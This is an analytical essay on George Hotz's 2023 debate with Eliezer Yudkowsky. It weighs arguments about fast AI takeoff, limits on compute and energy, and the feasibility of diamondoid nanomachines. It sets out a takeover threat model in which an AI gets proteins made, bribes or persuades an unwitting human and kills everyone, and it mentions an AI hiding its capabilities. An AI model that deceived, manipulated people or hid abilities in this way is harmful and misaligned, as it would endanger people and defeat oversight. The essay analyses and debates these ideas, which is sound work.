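# George Hotz's objections to fast AI takeoff and diamondoid nanotechnology in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

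## What Hotz and Yudkowsky were arguing about

On 15 August 2023, George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the dangers of artificial intelligence for about ninety minutes, live on Twitter and YouTube. They argued about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds such an AI with present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Hotz thinks it will arrive too gradually to kill everyone, and that the best-known account of how it would do so requires more than any intelligence could achieve.

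Hotz, born in 1989, became known at seventeen for unlocking the original iPhone. He later reverse-engineered the PlayStation 3, for which Sony sued him, and from 2015 worked on comma.ai, his vehicle-automation company. By the time of the debate he was also writing tinygrad, a software framework for neural networks. He had been more worried about the future in 2016, when, according to a USENIX speaker biography, *George Hotz*, he thought that "we have about 19 years left on this planet". Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and has spent much of his career arguing that a self-improving AI would be lethal unless its builders gave it the right goals beforehand.

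Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel moderated and rarely intervened. Hotz chose the topics and raised one challenge after another, while Yudkowsky defended a position he had held in print for years. The debate was lively to watch, but Hotz often moved on just as a challenge was getting interesting. Miessler (2023) made the fair complaint in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that the two "fail to isolate the disagreements".

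Viewers who published notes on the debate paraphrased both speakers, and some of them favored one side, so their notes are better evidence for the order of the arguments than for anyone's exact words. Hotz's post on his own blog the next day is a more reliable source for his wording.

### Takeoff, foom and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone could expect human-level AI only in 2090 and still expect superintelligence a weekend later. The debaters did not always distinguish the two questions. Near the end, Hotz said he had come to argue against a foom in under ten years, which might be a claim about when takeoff starts or about how long it lasts.

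"Foom" is Yudkowsky's older word for a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes a better AI, which makes a better one still. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a long exchange of blog posts from 2008 in which Yudkowsky explained this mechanism with the example of a bond. Suppose the bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money. After t years the owner has received 10t dollars, a straight line of the form y = m·t. If the owner instead buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y. The solution is the exponential curve of compound interest, y = e^(mt).

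Yudkowsky argued that people have so far used computers to design better computers without the computers redesigning human brains in turn. Once an AI does the research itself, each gain in its ability also helps it produce further gains. He did not think anyone could predict a real AI's future by solving equations for this feedback, but he thought the equations made a moderate pace of improvement unlikely. A self-improving system should either peter out, like a compiler that rewrites itself once, runs 50% faster and never finds another improvement, or go foom, meaning that its ability increases explosively. He wrote that a pace in between would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

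He also compared such an AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then yields a total of 1 + k + k² + … improvements. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 and the process dies out. If k is above 1, the pile has gone critical and the total grows until something runs out. The speed also depends on how long each round takes, so a process with k slightly above 1 and a year between rounds would be slow. This matters for what Hotz later conceded, because a person can accept recursive self-improvement, even the kind that keeps going, and still consistently deny foom.

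Yudkowsky's argument needed less speed than his critics tend to assume. In the same exchange he wrote that his core argument "does not require one-week speed", and that a foom lasting two years would be enough. He was counting time in processor steps. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 of them in a week and somewhat under 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Two years is already a slow takeoff on the usual division, so "foom" and "fast takeoff" did not mean quite the same thing even in 2008.

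The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in that exchange, thought that most progress comes from many small innovations that spread among many competitors. He put the chance that one AI would suddenly go from nearly helpless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. They debated this again in person in 2011, and Hanson was still unconvinced in 2013. Foom was therefore an old idea, and still disputed, by the time of the 2023 debate.

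### The diamondoid scenario

Hotz's "diamond nanobots" come from Yudkowsky's writing. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would be lethal. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of the list. It has a new introduction, but the passage on nanotechnology is unchanged.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and post them back. It bribes or persuades a human, who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI, to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble themselves into a first-stage "nanofactory". The nanofactory builds the real nanomachinery, which builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". Strictly, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but people who write about molecular machines use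 "diamondoid" loosely for any very stiff, diamond-like material. The "bacteria" are evidently germ-sized machines that copy themselves, using energy from sunlight and carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Perhaps they clump together into tiny rockets or jets and ride the jet stream round the world. They enter people's bloodstreams, hide there, and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky concludes that losing to a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as a world in which everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

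Yudkowsky offers this scenario as an example of a more general claim, that a sufficiently capable mind with an ordinary channel to the outside world could easily work its way up to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Readers have often treated it as a specific prophecy instead. The need for independence from human infrastructure explains some of the scenario's odder details. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed human power stations and chip factories would soon stop running, but it could avoid this if it had machines that live on sunlight and air.

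Yudkowsky calls the diamondoid bacteria scenario a lower bound. He means that physical analysis has already shown that nanotechnology can do at least enough for the scenario to work. In his view, a superintelligence would find this method or a better one, and a better one would be even worse for us. The form of the argument is respectable, but it assumes that diamondoid bacteria can be built and that some mind could work out how to build them without decades of experiment. If either assumption is false, the scenario is not a lower bound. His general claim would still stand, but it would need another example.

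*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of dangerous ability. Yudkowsky lists several kinds of AI that humanity would have to get right on the first try. One is a system smart enough to design a nanofactory and hire someone to mix it. Others would not need nanotechnology, at least at first, such as an AI that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or one that can manipulate people as if they were machinery. He also gives "build nanotechnology" as an example of a problem where a million failed practice runs would be too expensive, so an AI would have to succeed by reasoning far beyond anything it had trained on.

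Hotz attacked this last assumption most directly. In his post, he gave "one-shotting diamond nanobots", or getting them right on the first try, as an example of a search that would remain very hard even for a superintelligence. Hanson had felt a similar unease in 2008, when the story was vaguer, and told Yudkowsky that conquering the world might need more than "a few mail-order proteins". He was troubled by how much the story assumed the AI would know. A week-old machine with no visible achievement except an order for proteins was supposed to know how to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

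### The opening statements

Hotz conceded that recursive self-improvement is possible. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, the view that a mind of any intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. But he rejected the idea that an AI could undergo runaway self-improvement entirely on a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

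The concession about goals does not establish that an AI would harm people, since it could be indifferent to them without having any reason to harm them. Yudkowsky therefore also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with very different aims would want many of the same means to them, especially resources. His stock example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It has nothing against humans, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Hotz was less ready to accept this thesis, and suggested later in the debate that an AI looking for atoms would find Jupiter an easier target than humans, who would fight back.

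Yudkowsky first replied that his conclusion does not depend on the rate of progress in the server farm scenario. It requires only a large enough gap between what an AI can do and what humanity can do with all its tools, however long that gap takes to open. He then asked Hotz how large a gap, in ability and in speed of thought, would be enough to doom humanity. A direct answer would have helped focus the next hour of the debate, but Hotz asked about timing instead. Yudkowsky said that the dates and the order in which abilities arrive are much harder to predict than the end point, though he expected AGI within their lifetimes.

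Much of the later discussion was about whether superintelligences could make binding agreements with one another and so combine against humanity. Hotz denied that they could. The next day, saying he was "spitballing", he thought the crux was close to this, in whether future AIs would resemble formal systems, whose behaviour others can prove things about, or "inscrutable weight matrices" like today's neural networks. (A crux is a point that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it.) That is a real question, but it concerns how superintelligences would treat each other once they exist, while his opening challenge was about whether one could appear quickly and kill with nanomachines.

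### Three questions

That challenge and the reply to it run together three disagreements:

1. Is takeoff slow?
2. Can anyone, a superintelligence included, make the nanomachines?
3. Does the danger depend on either?

On takeoff, Hotz argued mainly from quantities, such as how much computing the world's machines and brains can do, how quickly the machines' share is growing, and how much energy thinking uses. He expected the rise of thinking machines to be "slow and predictable", as the rise of engines had been. He would be delighted by an economy that doubled every two years but frightened by one that doubled every day. Several times in the debate he said that he and Yudkowsky had agreed there would be no foom. Yudkowsky denied having agreed, and said that he still disputed the point but did not regard it as a crux. A viewer wrote in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that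 they had "glossed over too quickly" a matter on which they really differed.

Diamondoid nanomachines could be out of reach for two reasons. The laws of physics might not allow them, or working designs might be so rare among the possible ones that finding one would take a long programme of experiments, however much thought went into it. Hotz argued the second. His case would be stronger if the machines were also physically impossible, but it does not depend on that.

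At the start, Hotz singled out the claim that an AI improves itself explosively on a server farm and kills everyone with diamond nanobots. Refuting either part would refute the whole claim, and he had promising objections to both. Yudkowsky chose to defend a weaker claim, which is harder to refute. It requires only that AI somehow get far enough ahead of humanity and then have some way to win. Hotz could be right about both takeoff and nanobots without refuting this claim, unless slower progress is itself safer. He thought it was, arguing that people would have time to work out how to give AI the goals they intend, and that they would know when to shut it down if they knew the pace.

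## Whether limits on compute and energy make takeoff slow

### Sixteen doublings

Hotz's case for a slow takeoff rests mostly on a short calculation in his post of 16 August 2023. He estimated the compute (computing capacity) of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops, and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. One zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second. He did not know whether people or machines work together better, and treated them as equal. Humans then have 80,000 times as much compute, a little more than 2^16, so machine compute must double just over 16 times to catch up. He estimated that industry was making 0.5 zettaflops of new compute a year, enough to match the existing 2 in four years, so he used four years as the doubling time. At that rate, machines would take about 65 years to catch up, reaching parity in the late 2080s.

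The estimate of a brain's computing power is the least certain number in this calculation, but it affects the timeline least. Dividing 160,000 zettaflops among eight billion people gives 2 × 10^16 operations per second per brain. Nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of ten, but a tenfold error would add or remove only 3.3 doublings, or 13 years. An error in the doubling time would matter more because it would change the length of all sixteen doublings.

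If factories kept making 0.5 zettaflops a year, the machines would need 320,000 years to catch up. Hotz saw this and assumed that production "keeps up in percent", staying at a quarter of the existing stock. But because growth compounds, a stock that grows by a quarter each year doubles in 3.1 years, not the four Hotz used. This shortens the time to parity to 51 years. The error is minor, and scrapping 6% of the old machines each year would bring the doubling time back to four years.

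His growth rate is a bigger problem. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Global AI Computing Capacity Is Doubling Every 7 Months* that the capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, sixteen doublings would take less than ten years. Hotz counted every machine, not just AI chips, but AI chips growing that fast would soon make up most of the total capacity.

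Hotz also did not account for better software. If programmers halve the compute needed for a given result every two years, software doubles effective compute twice in four years. Hardware doubles it once more in that time, for a total of three doublings.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Years from 2023 to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz's post | 4 years | 65 |
| Production stays at a quarter of the stock, and nobody scraps old machines | 3.1 years | 51 |
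| Hotz's hardware, with software that halves the compute needed every two years | 1.3 years | 22 |
| Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips, with no credit for software | 7 months | 9.5 |

The last row is a poor forecast because of the power it would require, which favours Hotz's argument. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time of the debate, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. Matching his figure for humanity would take 160 billion of them, drawing about 110 terawatts, roughly thirty times the average output of the world's power stations. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 0.16 terawatts. Unless chips become far more efficient, growth in AI compute will slow well before it matches humanity's.

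A takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement needs only enough machine thinking to do AI research, which few people do, so parity with all of humanity need not be the threshold. On Hotz's own numbers, the machines of 2023 already had the raw compute of 100,000 brains, but they lacked software that could use it to do a researcher's job. His tally shows that machines could not soon outnumber us in brain-equivalents, but it doesn't rule out that they could soon improve themselves.

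### How close the brain is to the Landauer limit

Hotz expected chips to run out of room for improvement soon because of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires heat released elsewhere to offset that reduction. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

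In his post, Hotz wrote that present silicon is 10 to 10,000 times above the limit and that the brain is "pretty close" to it because evolution optimized so heavily for efficiency. When asked about this in the debate, Yudkowsky put the brain roughly a million times above the limit.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at the minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Suppose it performs 10^16 operations a second, half the figure in Hotz's tally. If each operation erases one bit, the brain uses nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than it must. If each erases a hundred bits, the gap is still about four orders of magnitude. To operate at the limit, the brain would have to erase some 700,000 bits per operation, which is hard to believe if an operation is something like one signal crossing one synapse.

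Yudkowsky's estimate is at the high end of the reasonable range, and Hotz's is well outside it. Hotz could fairly reply that no practical device can run on the minimum energy. A switch needs perhaps fifty times as much to keep heat from flipping it at random, and a brain must also use energy to send signals along its fibres. Evolution may well have come close to the best that wet tissue can do, but that limit would not apply to chips, which are made of different materials.

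Even if the brain were as energy-efficient as physics allows, a system with more power could compute more, because the limit only sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. If it were filled with H100s, which by Hotz's figures are hundreds of times less efficient than a brain, it would still do the work of about 70,000 brains, ignoring the power needed for cooling. Hotz himself said that evolution could have made human brains bigger but that the extra power they used would have been a bad tradeoff for our ancestors, and an AI company with its own power station faces a different tradeoff.

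The energy needed to process a bit also doesn't determine how many bits must be processed to solve a problem. A simple method of sorting a million names compares every name with every other, which takes about 10^12 comparisons. A good method needs about 2 × 10^7, so it uses roughly 1/50,000 of the energy on the same chip, under the same thermodynamic limits. Much of what people mean by a smarter AI is this kind of reduction in the computation a problem takes.

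### An economy that doubles every two years

Hotz then turned to the economy. World output grows about 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. He expected machines, "which double 10x faster", to slowly take over work, bringing the doubling time down to two years. He called that pace "awesome" and "very human approachable".

Hotz seems to have taken the factor of ten from elsewhere in the post, where he compared the machines' four-year doubling time with the 35 years the human population took to double at its fastest, in the 1960s. The economy doubles every 23 years, so machines that double every four grow only about six times faster. An economy run entirely by such machines would double every four years, unless each unit of compute also became more productive. Hotz's two-year doubling therefore requires the better software that he left out of his tally, as well as mines, ports and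 power lines that grow as fast as the chips do.

Whether a two-year doubling time is approachable is partly subjective. At that rate, the economy grows 41% a year and is 32 times larger after a decade. At 3% a year, the same expansion takes 117 years.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff in 2021, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If Hotz's economy, which doubles every two years, followed some years of growth at 9%, which doubles output in eight, Christiano would call the takeoff slow. A jump straight from 3% growth to 41% would be fast. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is very quick by the standards of economic history, and Christiano,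 the leading defender of the gradual view, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Growth in 2026 has not come near either. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) reported an annualized rate that would double American output in about sixteen years if it lasted. Business investment in the AI build-out contributed to that growth. World output would have to grow twice as fast to achieve Christiano's eight-year doubling.

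The figure would not reassure Yudkowsky much. He thinks output is a poor warning sign, because regulators can keep useful machines off the market for years and a capable AI might hide what it can do. He also doubts that smooth progress in a machine produces smooth effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year its IQ rises from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it rises from 66 to 200 transforms society. If abilities turn into effects this way, Hotz could be right about steady doublings and still be surprised by the effects of one of them.

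Christiano answers that before any AI is great at improving itself, some AI will be mediocre at it, and companies will put that one to work. He adds that companies, unlike evolution, are trying to make something useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a large and easy gain. This is a good argument against a sudden, unexpected jump in capability, but a weaker one for any particular speed, since the period of mediocre self-improvement could last only a year.

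### Whether scarce compute would stop the acceleration

All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same even when the researchers change. Yudkowsky had attacked that assumption years earlier in an imagined argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling every year and a half even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether chip designers who thought a million times faster than people would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If the time shrank in proportion to their speed, it would take them 47 seconds.

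Nobody expects 47 seconds, because thinking is only one input. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz (2026) described some of the other constraints from his experience shipping hardware at comma.ai. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat. A factory takes three months to make a chip. He wrote that it is "generally not the speed of humans that limits them". This is surely right if each round of improvement needs new hardware, and at three months a round, takeoff could not happen over a weekend.

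An AI that finds a better training method can use it on chips that are already running, without waiting for new hardware to be shipped. The serious question for Hotz's side is therefore whether a lack of compute also stalls software research, since researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips.

Economists describe the trade-off with a formula. Let L be the amount of research thinking and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. The rate of progress is then

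R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how well one input can stand in for the other. Now hold K at 1 and let AI make L enormous. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −1, unlimited thinking only doubles the rate of progress. With ρ at −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's rate, or a year's progress in eleven days. With ρ above zero there is no ceiling at all. Small differences in a number that is very hard to measure separate a mild speed-up from something close to foom.

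In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can substitute for compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their simpler model, thinking substitutes well for compute, so an acceleration could continue. Their other model accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading AI models do. In that model, thinking and compute are complements, so scarce compute would stop the acceleration. Four companies over ten years provide limited evidence, and none of them had an unlimited supply of researchers, which is the situation that matters for fast takeoff.

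Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at the institute Forethought, argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that compute probably would not limit the acceleration early on. Estimates of ρ from other industries come from modest changes in the mix of labour and capital, and he doubts that they hold for a vast increase in cognitive labour. Better researchers could also learn more from small experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs. These arguments make a low ceiling less likely but don't remove the ceiling, and they are stronger for the early part of an acceleration than for the whole way to superintelligence.

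More recent evidence comes from an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Mainly because of that estimate, the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A speed-up at one lab shows that extra thinking is useful on today's chips, but it is weaker evidence of how far such gains can go.

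Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and argue that changes in people and organizations will determine how quickly AI has effects. Their argument could hold for hospitals and ministries even if the AI Futures Project is right about laboratories. Laboratories matter more to Hotz's claim, because a self-improving AI does not have to wait for ministries to adopt it.

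### Hotz's forecasts, and his second thoughts

In the debate, Hotz said that there would be no superintelligence within ten years (before August 2033). When Yudkowsky asked how he knew, Hotz agreed that prediction is hard but cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars within ten years. This was an odd example, because Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. He may have meant a car that anyone can buy and that will drive anywhere, which would make the example stronger. By July 2026, he was listing self-driving cars among the products that excited him (Hotz 2026, *I love LLMs, I hate hype*).

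The forecast about superintelligence has almost seven years left. Hotz had also hedged it, almost to the point of withdrawing it, by allowing that AIs might surpass humans at every task, including AI design and manipulation, within ten years, though fifty years would not surprise him either.

In the summer of 2026 Hotz still saw AI as the next stage of ordinary computing. In the July post he described language models as a fancy autocomplete, a smart compiler and a better search engine, and mocked the idea that they would lead to a flash in the sky after which everything has changed. He wrote, "I'll bet you everything I have that this doesn't happen". He expected AI to create a great deal of value, but did not expect the leading labs to capture it. In his post on *AI 2040*, published the day before, he said he had once read Yudkowsky and believed in a hard takeoff, until he tried to make physical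 things. He thought machines would probably succeed humanity in the long run, but that there was "still no hard takeoff".

By the end of November he was less sure. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, Hotz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often wrote better small blocks of code than he did. On a week's homework from a university course, it was the only model to pass every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as its rivals'. Google's Gemini Neon beat him at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make graphics chips run fast, and such work is a large part of what he does on tinygrad. A team of Claude models built him a server that performed better than one he could have written in the same time. These are one programmer's trials, as 凤凰网's *越狱iPhone第一人霍兹：多款AI模型编程能力已超过我* (2026) pointed out, but few programmers are better placed to judge. According to the same Chinese news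 report, he expects to own, within a year or two, a model that runs on his own machines and is clearly smarter than he is.

Earlier in the year Hotz had thought that current methods were about to level off, because mediocre data must produce a mediocre model. "In retrospect, that was dumb", he now wrote. He was also "even more scared" of recursive self-improvement and of a single dominant AI. He reasoned that most software is extremely wasteful, a factor he had left out in 2023, and that far better programs on existing chips would amount to a "powder keg". Such a gain would need neither the sixteen doublings nor the three-month wait for a factory. Hotz still thinks it unlikely that anyone will gain an advantage large enough to wipe out everyone else, but he puts the chance above zero. He would support a pause in AI if one could happen by magic, but he opposes any pause that governments could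 enforce, because he fears whoever would be in charge of it.

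## Whether a superintelligence could design and build diamondoid machines

Hotz's objection to the nanobots doesn't depend on a slow takeoff. He aimed it at a superintelligence that already exists, however long it took to arrive. Spelled out, the argument in his post has three steps:

1. To design a nanobot, one must search a vast number of possible designs for one of the few that work.
2. Some searches stay hard for any intelligence. An example is finding the key to a message encrypted with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard that protects much of the world's internet traffic.
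3. Designing nanobots is a search of this kind, so even a superintelligence could not get them right on the first try.

"Search and optimization are not magic, they are just hard", Hotz wrote. The arithmetic supports him on AES. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all the world's machines, at his figure of 2 × 10^21 operations a second, could try one key per operation, they would need about 5 billion years to try every key. Machines with as much compute as he attributes to all human brains combined would still need 67,000 years.

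The argument's third step is the one that needs support, but it got little in the debate. Yudkowsky kept asking why nanobots should be so hard to find, and Hotz kept answering that it can't be done.

A large search space doesn't show that a search is hard, because partial success can guide the search. A good cipher gives no sign of partial success, so a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces output as meaningless as a key that is wrong throughout. A lock with 128 two-way switches has just as many settings, but if it clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, anyone can open it in at most 128 flips. Chemistry often gives this kind of feedback. A chain of 100 amino acids that can each take three positions has 3^100 possible shapes, over a billion times the number of 128-bit AES keys, yet many real proteins fold in under a second because each step towards a lower energy guides the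 next.

In another way, the comparison with AES makes the nanobot problem look too easy. Anyone with a candidate key can check it almost instantly by decrypting the message. The only ways to check a nanobot design are to simulate it or to build it, and "one-shotting" rules out building it first. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a pseudonymous computational physicist, reports that accurate simulations of quantum chemistry can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. So the comparison doesn't settle whether diamondoid machines are physically possible, whether anyone could design them without experiments, or whether anyone could build them quickly.

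### Hard searches in 2026

Hotz had a second example of a hard search. Formal languages such as Coq and Lean let a computer check every step of a program or proof. Hotz wrote that people rarely program in them because searching for programs is harder there, and that this difficulty is not specific to humans. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, along with a Lean version. The AI may have found the argument in ordinary mathematics and translated it afterwards, so searching in Lean may still be hard, but it is clearly not prohibitively hard.

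The theorem itself, which an AI proved, gives Hotz's position some support. It implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Almost every computer scientist takes this to mean that no fast method can do it in all cases, so some searches would stay hard even for AIs.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence that anyone can break AES. It does show how a seemingly hopeless search can become feasible when someone finds a structure that makes it unnecessary to try every key.

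Both results make it riskier to argue that a superintelligence can't find something because people haven't. But a computer can check a proof or test an attack on a cipher without any laboratory work, while nanobots would have to be tested in a laboratory.

### Bacteria, diamond and what physics allows

Near the end of the debate, Hotz called self-replication a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky pointed to bacteria in response. Hotz asked whether AIs were now supposed to use biology instead of silicon. He thought that was crazy and not the usual foom story. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that had already foomed would obviously not stick with silicon.

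Bacteria show that a machine about a micrometre across can copy itself from simple chemicals, and *E. coli* in a rich broth does so in about twenty minutes. If Hotz meant self-replication in general, he was wrong. But bacteria are floppy, and their parts meet by drifting about in water, so they are poor evidence that a dry, rigid machine could do the same. They also evolved over billions of years, through an enormous number of failed experiments, so they are poor evidence that anyone could design such a machine correctly on the first try.

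Yudkowsky thinks that engineers could still do much better than evolution. He has spoken of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", meaning machines that use covalent bonds, which are strong bonds formed by shared electrons, where living things use weaker forces. In response, *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* argues mainly that covalent bonds are already found throughout biology. They link the amino acids in every protein chain, while weaker forces, mainly hydrogen bonds, help hold the folded chain in shape.

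Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about the weakest link. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape, and flesh tears where the forces holding it together are weak. He said nature has no diamond bones because evolution changes designs by small steps, each of which must be useful, so it rarely finds anything that needs several new parts at once. A wheel and a bearing, for example, are useless without each other, and he knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel. An enzyme that makes diamond might likewise need three lucky changes together.

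This is a good reason not to treat the absence of diamond organisms as proof that they are impossible, but it isn't evidence that they are possible. The claim about strength also needs qualifying. Commenters pointed out that diamond is hard but brittle. One gave ordinary diamond a toughness of about 2 in the usual units, compared with 2 to 4 for bone, though specially made diamond can reach 26.6. Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected this. Another commenter, a physicist, thought the best carbon composites would outperform biological materials by less than a factor of ten, far less than the ratio between the bond strengths.

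Strength may also be the wrong property to aim for. An enzyme holds a molecule loosely, changes shape around it, helps it react and releases it, whereas a rigid tool that holds its cargo by a covalent bond has to break that bond to release it. The tool also needs highly reactive chemicals that would react with water or air, so it has to work in a vacuum. A free-living machine would have to maintain that vacuum inside a shell a micrometre wide while taking in raw materials from outside. Without liquid between them, its parts would tend to stick together. If the shell were diamond, the machine would have to open it to reproduce, and nobody knows how to remove carbon from diamond atom by atom at ordinary temperatures.

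None of these problems means that diamondoid machines would break a law of physics, and a design that changed several things at once might avoid some of them. Perhaps a factory could maintain the vacuum and build machines that don't reproduce. The problems count more against the self-copying "bacteria" of *AGI Ruin* than against nanotechnology in general. In the comments on titotal's investigation, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, gave 80% odds that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible in principle, while titotal gave 0 to 10%. Both put the odds at about 95% or higher that some self-replicating machine, made of whatever works best, could outdo natural organisms. Both admitted that these are guesses, but they suggest that the scenario's weakness is its reliance on diamond.

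### Twenty years of trying to place two atoms

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the original proposal in a 1991 thesis. He imagined factories whose molecular-scale belts, gears and arms would build products from the bottom up. They would use mechanosynthesis, pressing reactive parts together at chosen positions instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas.

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build such a factory out of diamondoid. They planned first to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then to assemble complex structures under program control, to run many assemblers in parallel, and finally to build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. In 1995 Drexler had given a rough date of 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had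 guessed 2010 at the latest.

Nearly all the collaboration's work was theoretical. In one paper that titotal examined, the researchers simulated a tool that deposits two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms readily bond to the surface, but the tool has trouble releasing them when it pulls away, because ripping them off again takes less energy than leaving them behind. titotal compared this to laying bricks with a hand glued to each one. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two of the tools would also fuse if they met face to face. The researchers later ran a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. Such a large disagreement between simulations is a reason to test the tool experimentally.

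The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic of the idea. His team started work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poor images of the surface. Much of the difficulty was practical. For example, researchers working on silicon can repair a damaged microscope tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface, but diamond is so hard that they have to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back again. The team moved to silicon, where it made a tiny mechanical switch. By about 2013 the research had almost stopped, and nobody had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

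titotal remarked that the theorists might have produced something more useful if they had also studied silicon. In 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, showed that it could deliberately and repeatedly place two carbon atoms on silicon. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle contributed to the concept and coauthored the main papers.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used an inverted form of scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. Here the sharp points are molecules that stand on the surface, and the moving part is a chip with a flat silicon face, on which the team builds. Each molecule is a cage of adamantane, the smallest diamondoid, with three legs, a germanium atom at the top and two carbon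 atoms above that. An iodine atom caps the carbon until a voltage removes it.

The team first strips two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a landing site. It then switches off the voltage and lowers the chip towards the molecule, 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, until a bond forms. When the team pulls the chip back, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks and the carbon stays on the silicon. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms, and added pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four atoms.

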